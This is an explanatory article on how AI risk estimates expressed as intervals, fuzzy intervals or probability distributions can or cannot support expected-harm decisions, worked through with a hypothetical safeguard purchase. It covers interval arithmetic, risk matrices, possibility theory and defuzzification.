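# Intervals and probability distributions in AI risk estimates: which can support decisions about expected harm

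## Expected harm and the decisions that depend on it

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause or worsen some harm, and how large that harm would be. Developers can use these estimates to decide whether to release a model, and regulators can use them to decide which systems need rules. The evidence is often thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the overall risk from biological and chemical weapons. With so little evidence, people may hesitate to give a single number. They can instead give a range, with a lowest and a highest plausible value, or a probability distribution, which also assigns probabilities to the values inside the range. The difference matters because many safety decisions depend on expected harm, which is an average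 weighted by probability.

### What expected harm measures

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible outcome, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this quantity "expected risk" and describe it as an average of the severities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 30% and does 1,000 units of harm, while the only other outcome has a probability of 70% and does none. The expected harm is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300 units, although neither outcome does 300 units.

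An estimate of AI risk shows how far the average can be from anything that would actually happen. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research centre GovAI, Righetti (2025) supposed that AI systems raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He concluded that if an operational study also gave significant results, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He equated this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. A rise of half a percentage point gives that many expected deaths only if such an epidemic kills about two million people on average, whereas in almost every year there would be no such epidemic and no deaths from one.

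The probability must also refer to a clearly defined event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance of harm from at least one interaction during a year is much higher, because the risk accumulates over users and time. An estimator who reports "a probability of 0.1%" without naming the event leaves out most of the information.

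Expected harm is not the only way to combine probability with severity. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of the two, which need not be their product. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if the two are multiplied, an extreme harm with a very low probability can come out as a minimal risk. They argue that EU lawmakers put severity first. The lawmakers prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because it severely affects people's rights, and did not make the ban depend on a probability. So a decision-maker may have good reasons to consider more than expected harm, but several ordinary comparisons are hard to make without it.

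### Ranking, thresholds and the price of a safeguard

Expected harm gives a common scale for ranking very different options. A developer with money for one project might have to choose between better protection against cyberattacks and stricter screening of questions about pathogens. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that estimators can express both risks in the same unit, such as expected fatalities or dollars of damage, and that this allows a consistent allocation of safety resources. However, Gasiola and colleagues consider money alien to freedom of expression or the rule of law, though they accept it as a measure of harm to property. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking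 ones, even when their accuracy is questionable.

A decision-maker can also test an estimate against a threshold, a limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Both rules specify a harm and limit its probability. A limit on expected harm instead uses one number to cover both rare disasters and frequent small losses, so the estimator must supply an average over all of them.

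Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead of either kind of limit. These thresholds are levels of model performance that trigger specific safeguards, and developers use them as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Koessler and colleagues thought this reasonable for the time being. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable.

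Finally, a decision-maker can use a simple cost-benefit rule, under which a safeguard is worth buying when it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Many industries give safety more weight than this. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. To apply either rule, someone has to estimate expected harm with and without the safeguard and take the difference.

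### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty in an estimate can be aleatory, which comes from variation or chance in the world, or epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates the distinction with a coin. Uncertainty about the result of a single toss is aleatory, because even someone who knows the coin's bias cannot predict it. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. A thousand tosses would largely settle whether the coin is fair, but the result of the next toss would still depend on chance.

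A calculation can separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. If a coin lands heads with probability q, the expected number of heads in 100 tosses is 100 × q. This figure already averages over chance, so the only unknown left is q. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes the same procedure for engineering decisions. The analyst can take the expectation over the aleatory quantities first, then study how the result depends on the epistemic ones. Claims about AI risk can also combine the two. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want risk models to support statements such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The expected damage is an average over chance, and the 90% is the estimator's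 confidence that this average exceeds $1 billion.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to a gap in knowledge) depends partly on who is modelling it. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), citing the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, defines aleatory uncertainty as uncertainty that the modeller does not expect to be able to reduce. An insurer may treat uncertainty about whether a cyberattack will succeed as aleatory, while an engineer who can test the target's defences treats much of it as epistemic.

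Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from gaps in knowledge. Touzet and colleagues attribute these gaps to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to models, and training methods that leave even developers unable to fully explain how their systems work. Experts also disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Researchers disagree about whether a probability distribution is the right way to express lack of knowledge. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, list distributions as the typical representation of aleatory uncertainty (chance), and intervals, fuzzy sets and evidence theory among the typical representations of epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). But many risk scientists recommend subjective probabilities, which express an assessor's degree of belief, for epistemic uncertainty as well.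 *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) says that both kinds of probability follow the same mathematics, that people generally accept probabilities for chance events, and that the controversy concerns only probabilities for lack of knowledge.

### How an estimator can state the risk

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who could report the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information as a single figure of 40% or as a range of 25% to 50%. With some further made-up figures, the same example can show all the main forms of risk estimate.

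- A point estimate is one number, such as 40%.
- An interval is a lower and an upper bound, such as 25% to 50%, with nothing said about the values between them.
- A fuzzy interval is a nested family of intervals, each labelled with a level from 0 to 1. The evaluator might give 25% to 50% at level 0, the widest range, and 38% to 42% at level 1, the most plausible core.
- A probability distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values, so that the evaluator might put a probability of 0.7 on the chance lying between 35% and 45%. Murray and colleagues use this form in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks for the organisation SaferAI.
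- Bounds on distributions leave the distribution itself partly open. The evaluator might say only that the probability of the chance being below 40% is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

Estimators often report only a point estimate. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no measure of variability. A single number can hide how much the result depends on the choice of method, especially for events that have never happened. For such an event, a frequentist, who bases probabilities on observed frequencies, may report a probability of zero, while a Bayesian, who updates a prior belief on evidence, will normally report something higher. A cautious estimator may report the upper end of a confidence range and a permissive one the lower end. Gasiola and colleagues fear that AI providers will pick whichever method gives them a low figure,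 a practice they call "risk hacking". Reporting a range makes the lack of knowledge visible and risk hacking harder, but it doesn't provide the average needed for the comparisons described above.

### An illustrative decision

Suppose that a company runs an AI model which some people try to misuse, and that the company must decide whether to buy a safeguard. It knows only the following ranges:

| Symbol | Meaning | Lowest value | Highest value |
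|---|---|---|---|
| N | misuse attempts a year | 10 | 100 |
| p | chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| D | harm per success, in millions of dollars | 1 | 100 |

The numbers are invented and don't describe any real model. The structure is less artificial, since Murray and colleagues also calculate risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the resulting harm.

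If N people try and each succeeds with probability p, the company should expect N × p successes a year. Each does D million dollars of harm, so the expected annual harm given the true rates is

H = N × p × D

The harm in any year could be higher or lower than H by chance. H averages over this variation, just as 100 × q does for the coin. The remaining uncertainty about H is epistemic, because the company does not know the true values of N, p and D.

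The safeguard costs $2 million a year and halves p, so it reduces expected annual harm from H = N × p × D to H/2. A company that knew H would buy the safeguard if the harm prevented, H/2, were greater than $2 million, which means if H were greater than $4 million. A company that does not know H has to average over the values H might take, so the safeguard is worth its cost exactly when the expected value of H exceeds $4 million.

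This rule assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome and counts a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of cost. A regulator who applied the "grossly disproportionate" test would also demand the safeguard at some levels of expected harm below $4 million. The company could reach the same decision by comparing total expected costs, which are H without the safeguard and H/2 + 2 with it (in millions), or by checking whether expected harm exceeds $4 million. All of these methods require an estimate of expected harm, H.

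Two cases within the company's ranges show why the expected value of H is hard to get. With 20 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.01 and $10 million of harm per success, H is $2 million, and the safeguard costs $2 million but prevents only $1 million of harm. With 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.02 and $20 million of harm per success, H is $20 million, and the same safeguard prevents $10 million of harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company knew one of these two cases was true. If both are equally likely, the expected value of H is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = $11 million, and the company should buy the safeguard. If the worse case has a probability of only 5%, the expected value is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = $2.9 million, and the company should not buy it. The safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of the worse case is above one in nine.

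The company's ranges include both cases but give no probability for either, so they lack the weights needed to calculate expected harm. This may rule ranges out as a basis for decisions about expected harm, or it may only limit which of those decisions they can support.

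## Interval arithmetic: what bounds guarantee and when they settle a choice

The company's ranges rule out some values without assigning probabilities to the rest. Interval arithmetic is a set of rules for calculating with such ranges. The company can use it to turn its bounds on attempts, success rate and damage into bounds on expected harm. For some safeguards, those bounds are enough to make the decision.

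### Rules for calculating with ranges

The notation [a, b] stands for a quantity that lies somewhere from a to b. Kreinovich, in *Probabilistic Interpretation of non-probabilistic approaches to uncertainty*, gives the rules for combining two such quantities:

| Operation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] | [5, 9] + [1, 2] = [6, 11] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] | [5, 9] − [1, 2] = [3, 8] |
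| [a, b] × [c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [5, 9] × [1, 2] = [5, 18] |
| [a, b] ÷ [c, d] | [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], if zero lies outside [c, d] | [5, 9] ÷ [1, 2] = [2.5, 9] |

Subtracting one interval from another pairs each end of the first with the opposite end of the second, because the smallest difference comes from taking away the largest amount. Multiplication requires all four products of the endpoints only when an interval contains negative numbers. For instance, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8].

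All of the company's inputs are positive, so the lowest values multiply to give the lowest result and the highest give the highest. The number of successes a year is N × p = [10 × 0.001, 100 × 0.1] = [0.01, 10]. Multiplying by the damage per success gives

H = [0.01, 10] × [1, 100] = [0.01, 1000] million dollars

Expected annual harm is therefore somewhere between $10,000 and $1 billion. The top of this range is 100,000 times the bottom, because multiplying the three inputs also multiplies their spreads (factors of 10, 100 and 100).

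### The containment guarantee

If every input lies within its bounds and the formula is right, interval arithmetic guarantees that the true result lies within the calculated bounds. This holds because each operation gives a range that contains every possible result, and the next operation starts from that range. Van Emden and Moa discuss this result as the "Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic" in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*. They complain that mathematicians often confuse an expression with the function it computes. The difference between the two matters for the company's decision.

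H lies in [0.01, 1000] however the inputs are related, whether attackers try more often or less often when success is easy. The expected value of H also lies within these bounds, whatever probabilities the company might later assign, because any weighted average of numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 is also in that range. Kreinovich interprets an interval as meaning that all one knows about the probability distribution is that it lies between the two ends.

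The bounds give no reason to prefer any value between them, and the decision can depend on which midpoint is used as the expected harm. The midpoint of H is about $500 million, and multiplying the midpoints of the three inputs gives about $140 million. Either figure would justify buying the safeguard. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is $3.2 million, which is below the $4 million needed to justify the purchase. *Breakthrough in Interval Data Fitting I. The Role of Hausdorff Distance* (2009) warns against ever treating an interval as a random variable spread evenly between its ends.

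The two conditions of the guarantee are also hard to meet for AI risk. If 300 people rather than 100 tried to misuse the model, H could reach $3 billion. If the model caused harm without a misuse attempt, the formula would leave that harm out. And estimators often give ranges that they do not claim are certain. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter. If each of the company's three ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all three did could be as low as 70%.

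Engineers have the opposite complaint, that guaranteed bounds are too wide to be useful. Fina and Kreinovich, in *What If the Resulting Interval Is Too Wide*, point out that the worst case usually requires every input to be at an extreme at once. They note that the tallest person in a random group is unlikely to also be the smartest and the oldest. They suggest moving both ends of each input range the same small fraction of the way to its midpoint, and prove that this is the only way to narrow a range that does not depend on the scale's units or starting point. If the company moved each end 10% of the way, H would run from about $0.5 million to $863 million. The company would have given up its guarantee and would still not know whether H was above $4 million.

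### When the same quantity appears twice

Some excess width comes purely from how someone writes the calculation. The company's total expected loss, in millions of dollars, is H = [0.01, 1000] without the safeguard and H/2 + 2 = [2.005, 502] with it. The company might subtract one from the other to find out how much the safeguard saves:

[0.01, 1000] − [2.005, 502] = [−501.99, 997.995]

This suggests that buying the safeguard could leave the company half a billion dollars worse off, which is absurd for a product that costs $2 million. The figure of −501.99 arises only if H is $10,000 in the world without the safeguard and $1 billion in the world with it. But N, p and D describe the same attackers and the same damage in both worlds, and the safeguard changes only the success rate, by half. The company should simplify before it puts in any ranges:

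H − (H/2 + 2) = H/2 − 2 = [−1.995, 498]

At worst, the company loses $1.995 million, the price of the safeguard minus the $5,000 of harm it prevents. The two expressions compute the same function, but interval arithmetic gives different bounds for them, which is why van Emden and Moa insist on distinguishing an expression from the function it computes.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide when a variable appears more than once in an expression. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) explains that the calculation loses the correlation between different occurrences of the same variable. For example, *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) evaluates 2x − x for x between 0 and 1 and gets [−1, 2], which doesn't show whether the result can be negative. Rewriting the expression as x gives [0, 1]. The wider interval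 still contains every true value, but it can hide the fact that a decision is easy.

The bounds are exact when each variable appears only once and the function is continuous, which Moore proved in 1966, according to *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020). H = N × p × D meets both conditions, so the company cannot tighten [0.01, 1000] by rearranging the formula. When an expression can't be simplified, an analyst can check whether the result always rises or always falls with each input, and if so calculate it only at the ends of the input ranges. The analyst can also cut a range in two, calculate each half and combine the answers. For 2x − x, one cut narrows [−1, 2] to [−0.5, 1.5]. Kreinovich notes that finding the exact range is, in general, computationally hard even for quadratic functions.

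The same mistake is easy to make when estimating how much an AI model adds to a risk. Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline risk with little or no use of AI, then estimate the "uplift" from AI. The number of attackers or the damage per attack may be uncertain but much the same with and without AI. Subtracting separate ranges for the two risks would then exaggerate the uncertainty about the uplift.

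### When the bounds are enough

Suppose first that the safeguard is free. The expected loss is [0.01, 1000] without it and [0.005, 500] with it. The saving is H/2 = [0.005, 500], which is positive at every point, so the company is better off with the safeguard whatever the true values of N, p and D, even though the two ranges of expected loss overlap almost completely. One option is said to dominate another when, as here, it does at least as well in every case the bounds allow and better in some.

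At a price of c million dollars, the saving is H/2 − c, and the result depends on the price:

| Annual price | Saving, in millions of dollars | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | [0.005, 500] | Buy |
| $4,000 | [0.001, 499.996] | Buy |
| $2 million | [−1.995, 498] | Nothing yet |
| $600 million | [−599.995, −100] | Do not buy |

Buying is the dominant option at any price under $5,000, and not buying is dominant at any price over $500 million. At any price in between, the company needs either better information or one of the decision rules for undecided ranges described in a later section.

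The general condition is simple to derive. Let x stand for one possible combination of N, p and D, and let

Δ(x) = loss without the safeguard at x − loss with the safeguard at x

If the paired difference Δ(x) is never negative, its average can't be negative either, so buying the safeguard is at least as good as not buying it under every probability distribution on the ranges. If Δ(x) is never positive, not buying is at least as good, by the same argument. If Δ(x) is positive at one point and negative at another, a distribution that puts nearly all its weight on the first point favours buying, and one that puts nearly all its weight on the second favours not buying. The ranges allow both distributions, so bounds alone settle a choice about expected harm only when Δ(x) never changes sign.

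If two ranges do not overlap, one option is certainly better, but this can also be true when they overlap, so overlap is the wrong test. The company can even rank two safeguards when the bounds do not show whether either is worth buying. Suppose a rival product halves the damage D instead of the success rate p, and costs $1 million instead of $2 million. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is H/2 + 1 with the rival and H/2 + 2 with the original product. The rival's expected loss is $1 million lower for every value of H, so the company can rule out the original without learning more about H.

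Pairing works only if the two options share their uncertain factors. If the company knew only that a free safeguard multiplied p by something between 0.3 and 0.7, the saving would be [0.3, 0.7] × [0.01, 1000] = [0.003, 700], and the safeguard would still dominate. If the multiplier could be as high as 1.1, perhaps because staff relied on the safeguard and watched users less closely, the saving could be as low as −$100 million and the safeguard would no longer dominate.

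A fixed limit on harm is easier to check. Fina and Kreinovich prove that a quantity is certain to stay within a limit exactly when its upper bound does. A regulator who capped expected annual harm at $1 billion could approve the company's model without a safeguard. With a cap of $100 million, the regulator could neither approve it nor show that its expected harm exceeded the cap.

More research might settle the $2 million choice, but the company would have to learn more about at least two of the three inputs, p, N and D. The safeguard is worth buying when p is above 4 ÷ (N × D), which is 4 ÷ [10, 10000] = [0.0004, 0.4]. The company's whole range for p, from 0.001 to 0.1, lies inside those bounds. So even if the company learned p exactly, buying would be worthwhile for some values of N and D but not for others. Learning only N or only D exactly would also leave the choice open.

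### Order-of-magnitude bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents in nuclear power and aerospace. They ask people assessing real AI systems to choose coarse ranges rather than exact probabilities, which they argue would be falsely precise for events that have never happened.

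Assessors describe how a feature of the AI system could lead to harm and break that path into steps. For misuse, they might multiply the probability that the model has a capability, the probability that someone misuses it if so, and the probability that harm follows. They then choose one of nine likelihood levels for the period of the assessment. Most levels are tenfold bands, from "1 in 10 to 1 in 1" at level 8 down to "1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million" at level 1. Level 0 covers probabilities from one in a trillion down, so a probability of one in a billion has no level.

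There are also six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money, jobs and environmental damage. These bands are wider than the likelihood bands, spanning a factor of 20 at the first level and more than 140 at the fifth.

A table called a risk matrix then converts each pair of levels into a rating from 0 to 9. The summary shows the highest rating when several scenarios concern the same group of features. It also uses the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues want to keep the worst scenarios visible, and an average might hide them.

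The bands themselves can support a decision. Suppose a scenario has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 and would cause at least $400 trillion in damage, the bottom of the highest severity level. Its expected harm is at least $4 billion. If the assessor has chosen the right bands, any safeguard that halves the probability and costs less than $2 billion is worth buying. This supports Wisakanto and colleagues' claim that decisions about global catastrophes depend more on the size of the harm and its plausibility than on a precise probability. The bands don't settle whether to buy the same safeguard at $10 billion, because the reduction in expected harm could be smaller or larger than that.

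### The case against risk matrices

Problems arise when an assessor replaces the bands with a rating. The standard criticism is still "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), by the risk analyst Cox. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, Cox showed that matrices can lump very different risks together and can rank risks in the wrong order. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more harmful events tend to be less likely, a random ranking can do better than the matrix.

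Later work has mostly added examples. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, based on an American military standard, in which the matrix reverses the order of two hazards. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported on a review of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices as a best practice. It listed "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating, among the known deficiencies. People still use matrices widely, and some are trying to fix them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) notes that existing matrices for official warnings can produce perverse results, and offers a more coherent version.

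In the AI matrix, every risk in the top category is greater than every risk in the bottom one. This meets the weakest of the three requirements that Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) lists from Cox's paper. Multiplying the bands shows that a scenario rated 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths. One rated 0 has fewer than 0.01, even if the worst outcome kills all 8 billion people alive.

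Closer ratings are much less reliable. A scenario rated 6 can have anywhere from 5 to almost 500,000 expected deaths. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) is rated 7, while a 0.05% chance of 100 million deaths (50,000 expected deaths) is rated only 6. Putting severity first can't justify this order, because the second scenario is also far more severe. Across the whole table, a rating at least four levels higher always means more expected deaths, but a rating three levels higher may not.

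Cox's warning about rare disasters is also relevant to AI risk assessments, which are likely to include both frequent small harms and very unlikely catastrophes. In the AI matrix, scenarios rated 6 range from a few per cent chance of 1,000 deaths to a one in 50 million chance of human extinction.

The ratings are especially poor at showing the value of a safeguard. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of a misuse incident that does $100 million of harm, and the company's safeguard reduces this to 15%. The rating is 4 both before and after, although the safeguard prevents $15 million of expected harm for $2 million. Taking the highest rating causes a similar problem. If ten scenarios are rated 6 and a safeguard eliminates nine of them, the highest rating is still 6.

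These faults in the conversion table and the summary do not affect the bands. Many of the matrices that Cox's followers criticise use only words or ranks, so nobody can recover the quantities behind them. But Wisakanto and colleagues give their bands numerical limits and require assessors to record the levels and reasoning for every scenario. A decision-maker with that record can ignore the rating, multiply the bands and check whether a safeguard is worth its cost at both ends of the resulting range.

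## Fuzzy intervals and the problem of turning them into an expected value

The company's staff may well believe that the true success rate is more plausibly near 0.01 than near either of their bounds, 0.001 and 0.1. The bounds alone don't express that belief, but a fuzzy interval can, because it adds narrower ranges with higher levels inside the outer bounds. These levels are not probabilities, although they resemble the weights needed to calculate expected harm and analysts often use them that way. Whether the company buys the safeguard depends on how it converts the fuzzy interval into a single figure.

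### Membership functions and alpha-cuts

A membership function gives every possible value a degree between 0 and 1. Analysts often use a triangle, written (a, b, c), in which the degree rises linearly from 0 at a to 1 at b, then falls linearly to 0 at c. If the company describes the success rate as (0.001, 0.01, 0.1), then 0.01 has degree 1, while 0.0055 and 0.055 both have degree 0.5. A trapezoid has a flat top instead of a peak, which suits an assessor who can't pick a single most plausible value.

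The alpha-cut at level α is the range of values whose degree is at least α. For a triangle it is

[a + α(b − a), c − α(c − b)]

By convention here, the cut at level 0 is the whole range from a to c. As the level rises, the cuts shrink, and each lies inside the cuts at lower levels. For the success rate, the cut is [0.001, 0.1] at level 0, [0.0055, 0.055] at level 0.5 and exactly 0.01 at level 1. An ordinary interval is the special case in which the cut is the same at every level.

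### Interval arithmetic at every level

The standard rule for calculating with fuzzy quantities is the extension principle of Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who founded fuzzy set theory in 1965. To find the degree of a possible output, the analyst lists every combination of inputs that would produce it. Each combination gets the lowest degree among its inputs, and the output gets the highest degree among its combinations. For the company's expected annual harm,

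degree of H = y: the highest value of min(degree of N, degree of p, degree of D) over all N, p and D with N × p × D = y

Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, illustrate the principle by adding two fuzzy numbers. The first is 2 with degree 0.4 or 3 with degree 1, and the second is 5 with degree 1 or 6 with degree 0.6. A total of 8 can come from 2 + 6, which has degree 0.4 (the lower of 0.4 and 0.6), or from 3 + 5, which has degree 1. The total takes the higher of these two degrees, so 8 has degree 1. By the same rule, 7 has degree 0.4 and 9 has degree 0.6.

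Alpha-cuts remove the need to list every combination of inputs, which would be impossible when the inputs vary continuously. If the formula is continuous and the input cuts are closed intervals, the output's cut at any level is the range of results from the input cuts at that level. Fuzzy arithmetic is therefore interval arithmetic repeated at each level, and it has the same dependency problem when an analyst works through a formula one operation at a time. The company should still simplify the saving from the safeguard to H/2 − 2 before substituting fuzzy quantities.

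Suppose the company's staff describe all three inputs as triangles, with N as (10, 30, 100), p as (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) and D as (1, 10, 100). The outer bounds are the same as before. Because H rises with each input, the company can multiply the three lower ends and the three upper ends at each level:

| Level | N | p | D | H, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.01 | 10 | 3 |
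| 0.75 | [25, 47.5] | [0.00775, 0.0325] | [7.75, 32.5] | [1.5, 50] |
| 0.5 | [20, 65] | [0.0055, 0.055] | [5.5, 55] | [0.6, 197] |
| 0.25 | [15, 82.5] | [0.00325, 0.0775] | [3.25, 77.5] | [0.16, 496] |
| 0 | [10, 100] | [0.001, 0.1] | [1, 100] | [0.01, 1000] |

In general, the ends of the cut at level α are

lower end of H = 0.01 × (1 + 2α) × (1 + 9α)²

upper end of H = 1000 × (1 − 0.7α) × (1 − 0.9α)²

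The inputs are triangles but H is not, because multiplying them produces curved sides. Some analysts ignore this and draw a triangle through the three corner values, here (0.01, 3, 1000). At level 0.5, this approximation gives an upper end of about $500 million instead of $197 million. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) note in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* that such approximations generally overestimate the probability of failure and have no formal guarantee of accuracy.

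At level 1, H is $3 million, which is below the $4 million break-even point and favours not buying. However, every cut up to about level 0.985 contains $4 million, so the cuts at almost all levels don't settle whether to buy.

### Vagueness and possibility

To get further, the company has to decide what its levels mean. They can describe how well a number fits a word. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (Lawson, 2024) uses degrees this way in a system for forecasting ozone pollution, where a wind speed of one metre per second might count as "calm" to degree 0.8. If the company's staff say that "about 1%" of attempts succeed, a degree of 0.5 for 5.5% could mean that calling 5.5% "about 1%" is a stretch but tolerable. Such degrees describe how people use language. Someone who knew the exact success rate could still hesitate over whether to call it "about 1%", and averaging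 the degrees would not give an expected harm.

The levels can also describe how far the assessor's knowledge leaves a value open, as they do in possibility theory. A level of 0 means that the assessor rejects the value as impossible, and a level of 1 means that nothing the assessor knows counts against it. Many values can have level 1, and someone who knows nothing gives level 1 to all of them. Several alternative values can't each have probability 1, because their probabilities have to add up to 1.

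Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, explain how Zadeh derived possibilities from words. If all one knows is that John is tall, the possibility that he has a given height is the degree to which that height counts as tall. The same curve represents both the possibility and the degree of tallness, which may be why people confuse them. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* introduces a membership degree as a measure of how much a number resembles "approximately 0.3", then offers an alternative reading as trust that the quantity equals that number. The calculations are identical, but only a reading in terms of belief could support a decision about expected harm.

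Possibility theory assigns two numbers to any claim. The possibility of the claim is the highest degree of any value that would make it true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. On the quantitative version of the theory, these numbers bound the claim's probability:

necessity ≤ probability ≤ possibility

For the company, the claim that H exceeds $4 million has a possibility of about 0.985. Its necessity is 0, because H = $3 million has degree 1 and would make the claim false. The fuzzy interval therefore allows the claim's probability to be anything from 0 to about 98.5%. The fuzzy interval is more informative about wide ranges, because H has a probability of at least 1 − α of being in the cut at level α. H therefore has at least a 50% chance of being between $0.6 million and $197 million, and at least a 75% chance of being between $0.16 million and $496 million.

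These bounds require a numerical scale. Dubois and Prade also describe an ordinal version of the theory, in which the degrees only rank values by plausibility. If an assessor chose 0.5 only to mean "less plausible than the peak", that figure does not bound a probability, and the company could not use it to calculate an average.

### Five ways to get one number

Many users of fuzzy methods reduce the result to a single number, a step known as defuzzification. There are several rules for doing it, and the company's decision depends on the rule:

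| Rule | H, in millions of dollars | Decision at a price of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Take the peak | 3 | Do not buy |
| Find the centroid of each input, then multiply | 64 | Buy |
| Average the alpha-cut midpoints, giving higher levels more weight | 71 | Buy |
| Average the alpha-cut midpoints equally | 150 | Buy |
| Find the centroid of H | 288 | Buy |

The peak does not depend on how far the harm might extend, so it would still be $3 million if the upper bound on damage per success were $10 billion. The average of the cuts' midpoints over all levels from 0 to 1 does depend on the width. Schneider (2020) calls this average the "possibilistic mean value" in *New definitions (measures) of skewness, mean and dispersion of fuzzy numbers*. One variant weights each level by its height, which reduces the influence of the wide cuts at the bottom.

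The centroid is the balance point of the area under the membership function. For a triangle, it is (a + b + c)/3. Taking the centroid of each input first gives 46.7 attempts, a success rate of 0.037 and $37 million of harm per success, which multiply to $64 million. Multiplying the fuzzy inputs first and then taking the centroid gives $288 million, more than four times as much from the same estimates and the same rule.

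Four of the five rules favour buying, but their agreement depends on the price, so it is no reason to trust the majority. If the safeguard cost $50 million, the break-even point would be H = 100, and only two of those four rules would still favour buying.

None of these figures is an expected value without a further assumption. The centroid of H is the mean of a probability distribution only if someone divides the membership function by its total area and treats the result as a probability density. Schneider calls this conversion formally correct but "without content" unless someone can explain what random quantity the density describes and how it relates to the fuzzy estimate.

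In the company's case, the conversion also gives H a 99% chance of exceeding $4 million, although the staff consider $3 million the most plausible figure. This happens because the right-hand side of the membership function is over 300 times as wide as the left. The new density gives H a 56% chance of exceeding $197 million, but under the possibility reading that chance can be at most 50%. The company's own estimate therefore rules out the density used to compute the centroid. Some of the distributions it allows average $288 million, but others average far less, and the centroid gives no reason to choose between them.

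The average of the midpoints is easier to justify, because it is the expected value if someone picks a level at random and then spreads the probability evenly over the cut at that level. The possibility reading allows this distribution, but it also allows one that always takes the lower end of the cut and one that puts all the probability on $3 million. The fuzzy interval gives no reason to prefer any of these distributions.

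### The mean interval

Dubois and Prade proposed keeping the whole range of averages in *The mean value of a fuzzy number* (1987). They defined a lower and an upper expectation for a fuzzy quantity, using the fact that possibilities are a kind of upper probability. As Quantargo's *Calculate the Expected Interval of a Fuzzy Number*, a page of software documentation, sets out the formula, the lower expectation is the average of the cuts' lower ends over all levels, and the upper expectation is the average of their upper ends:

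mean interval = [∫ lower end dα, ∫ upper end dα], with α running from 0 to 1

Expanding the company's two expressions for the ends of H and integrating gives

lower expectation = 0.01 × (1 + 10 + 39 + 40.5) = 0.9

upper expectation = 1000 × (1 − 1.25 + 0.69 − 0.142) = 298

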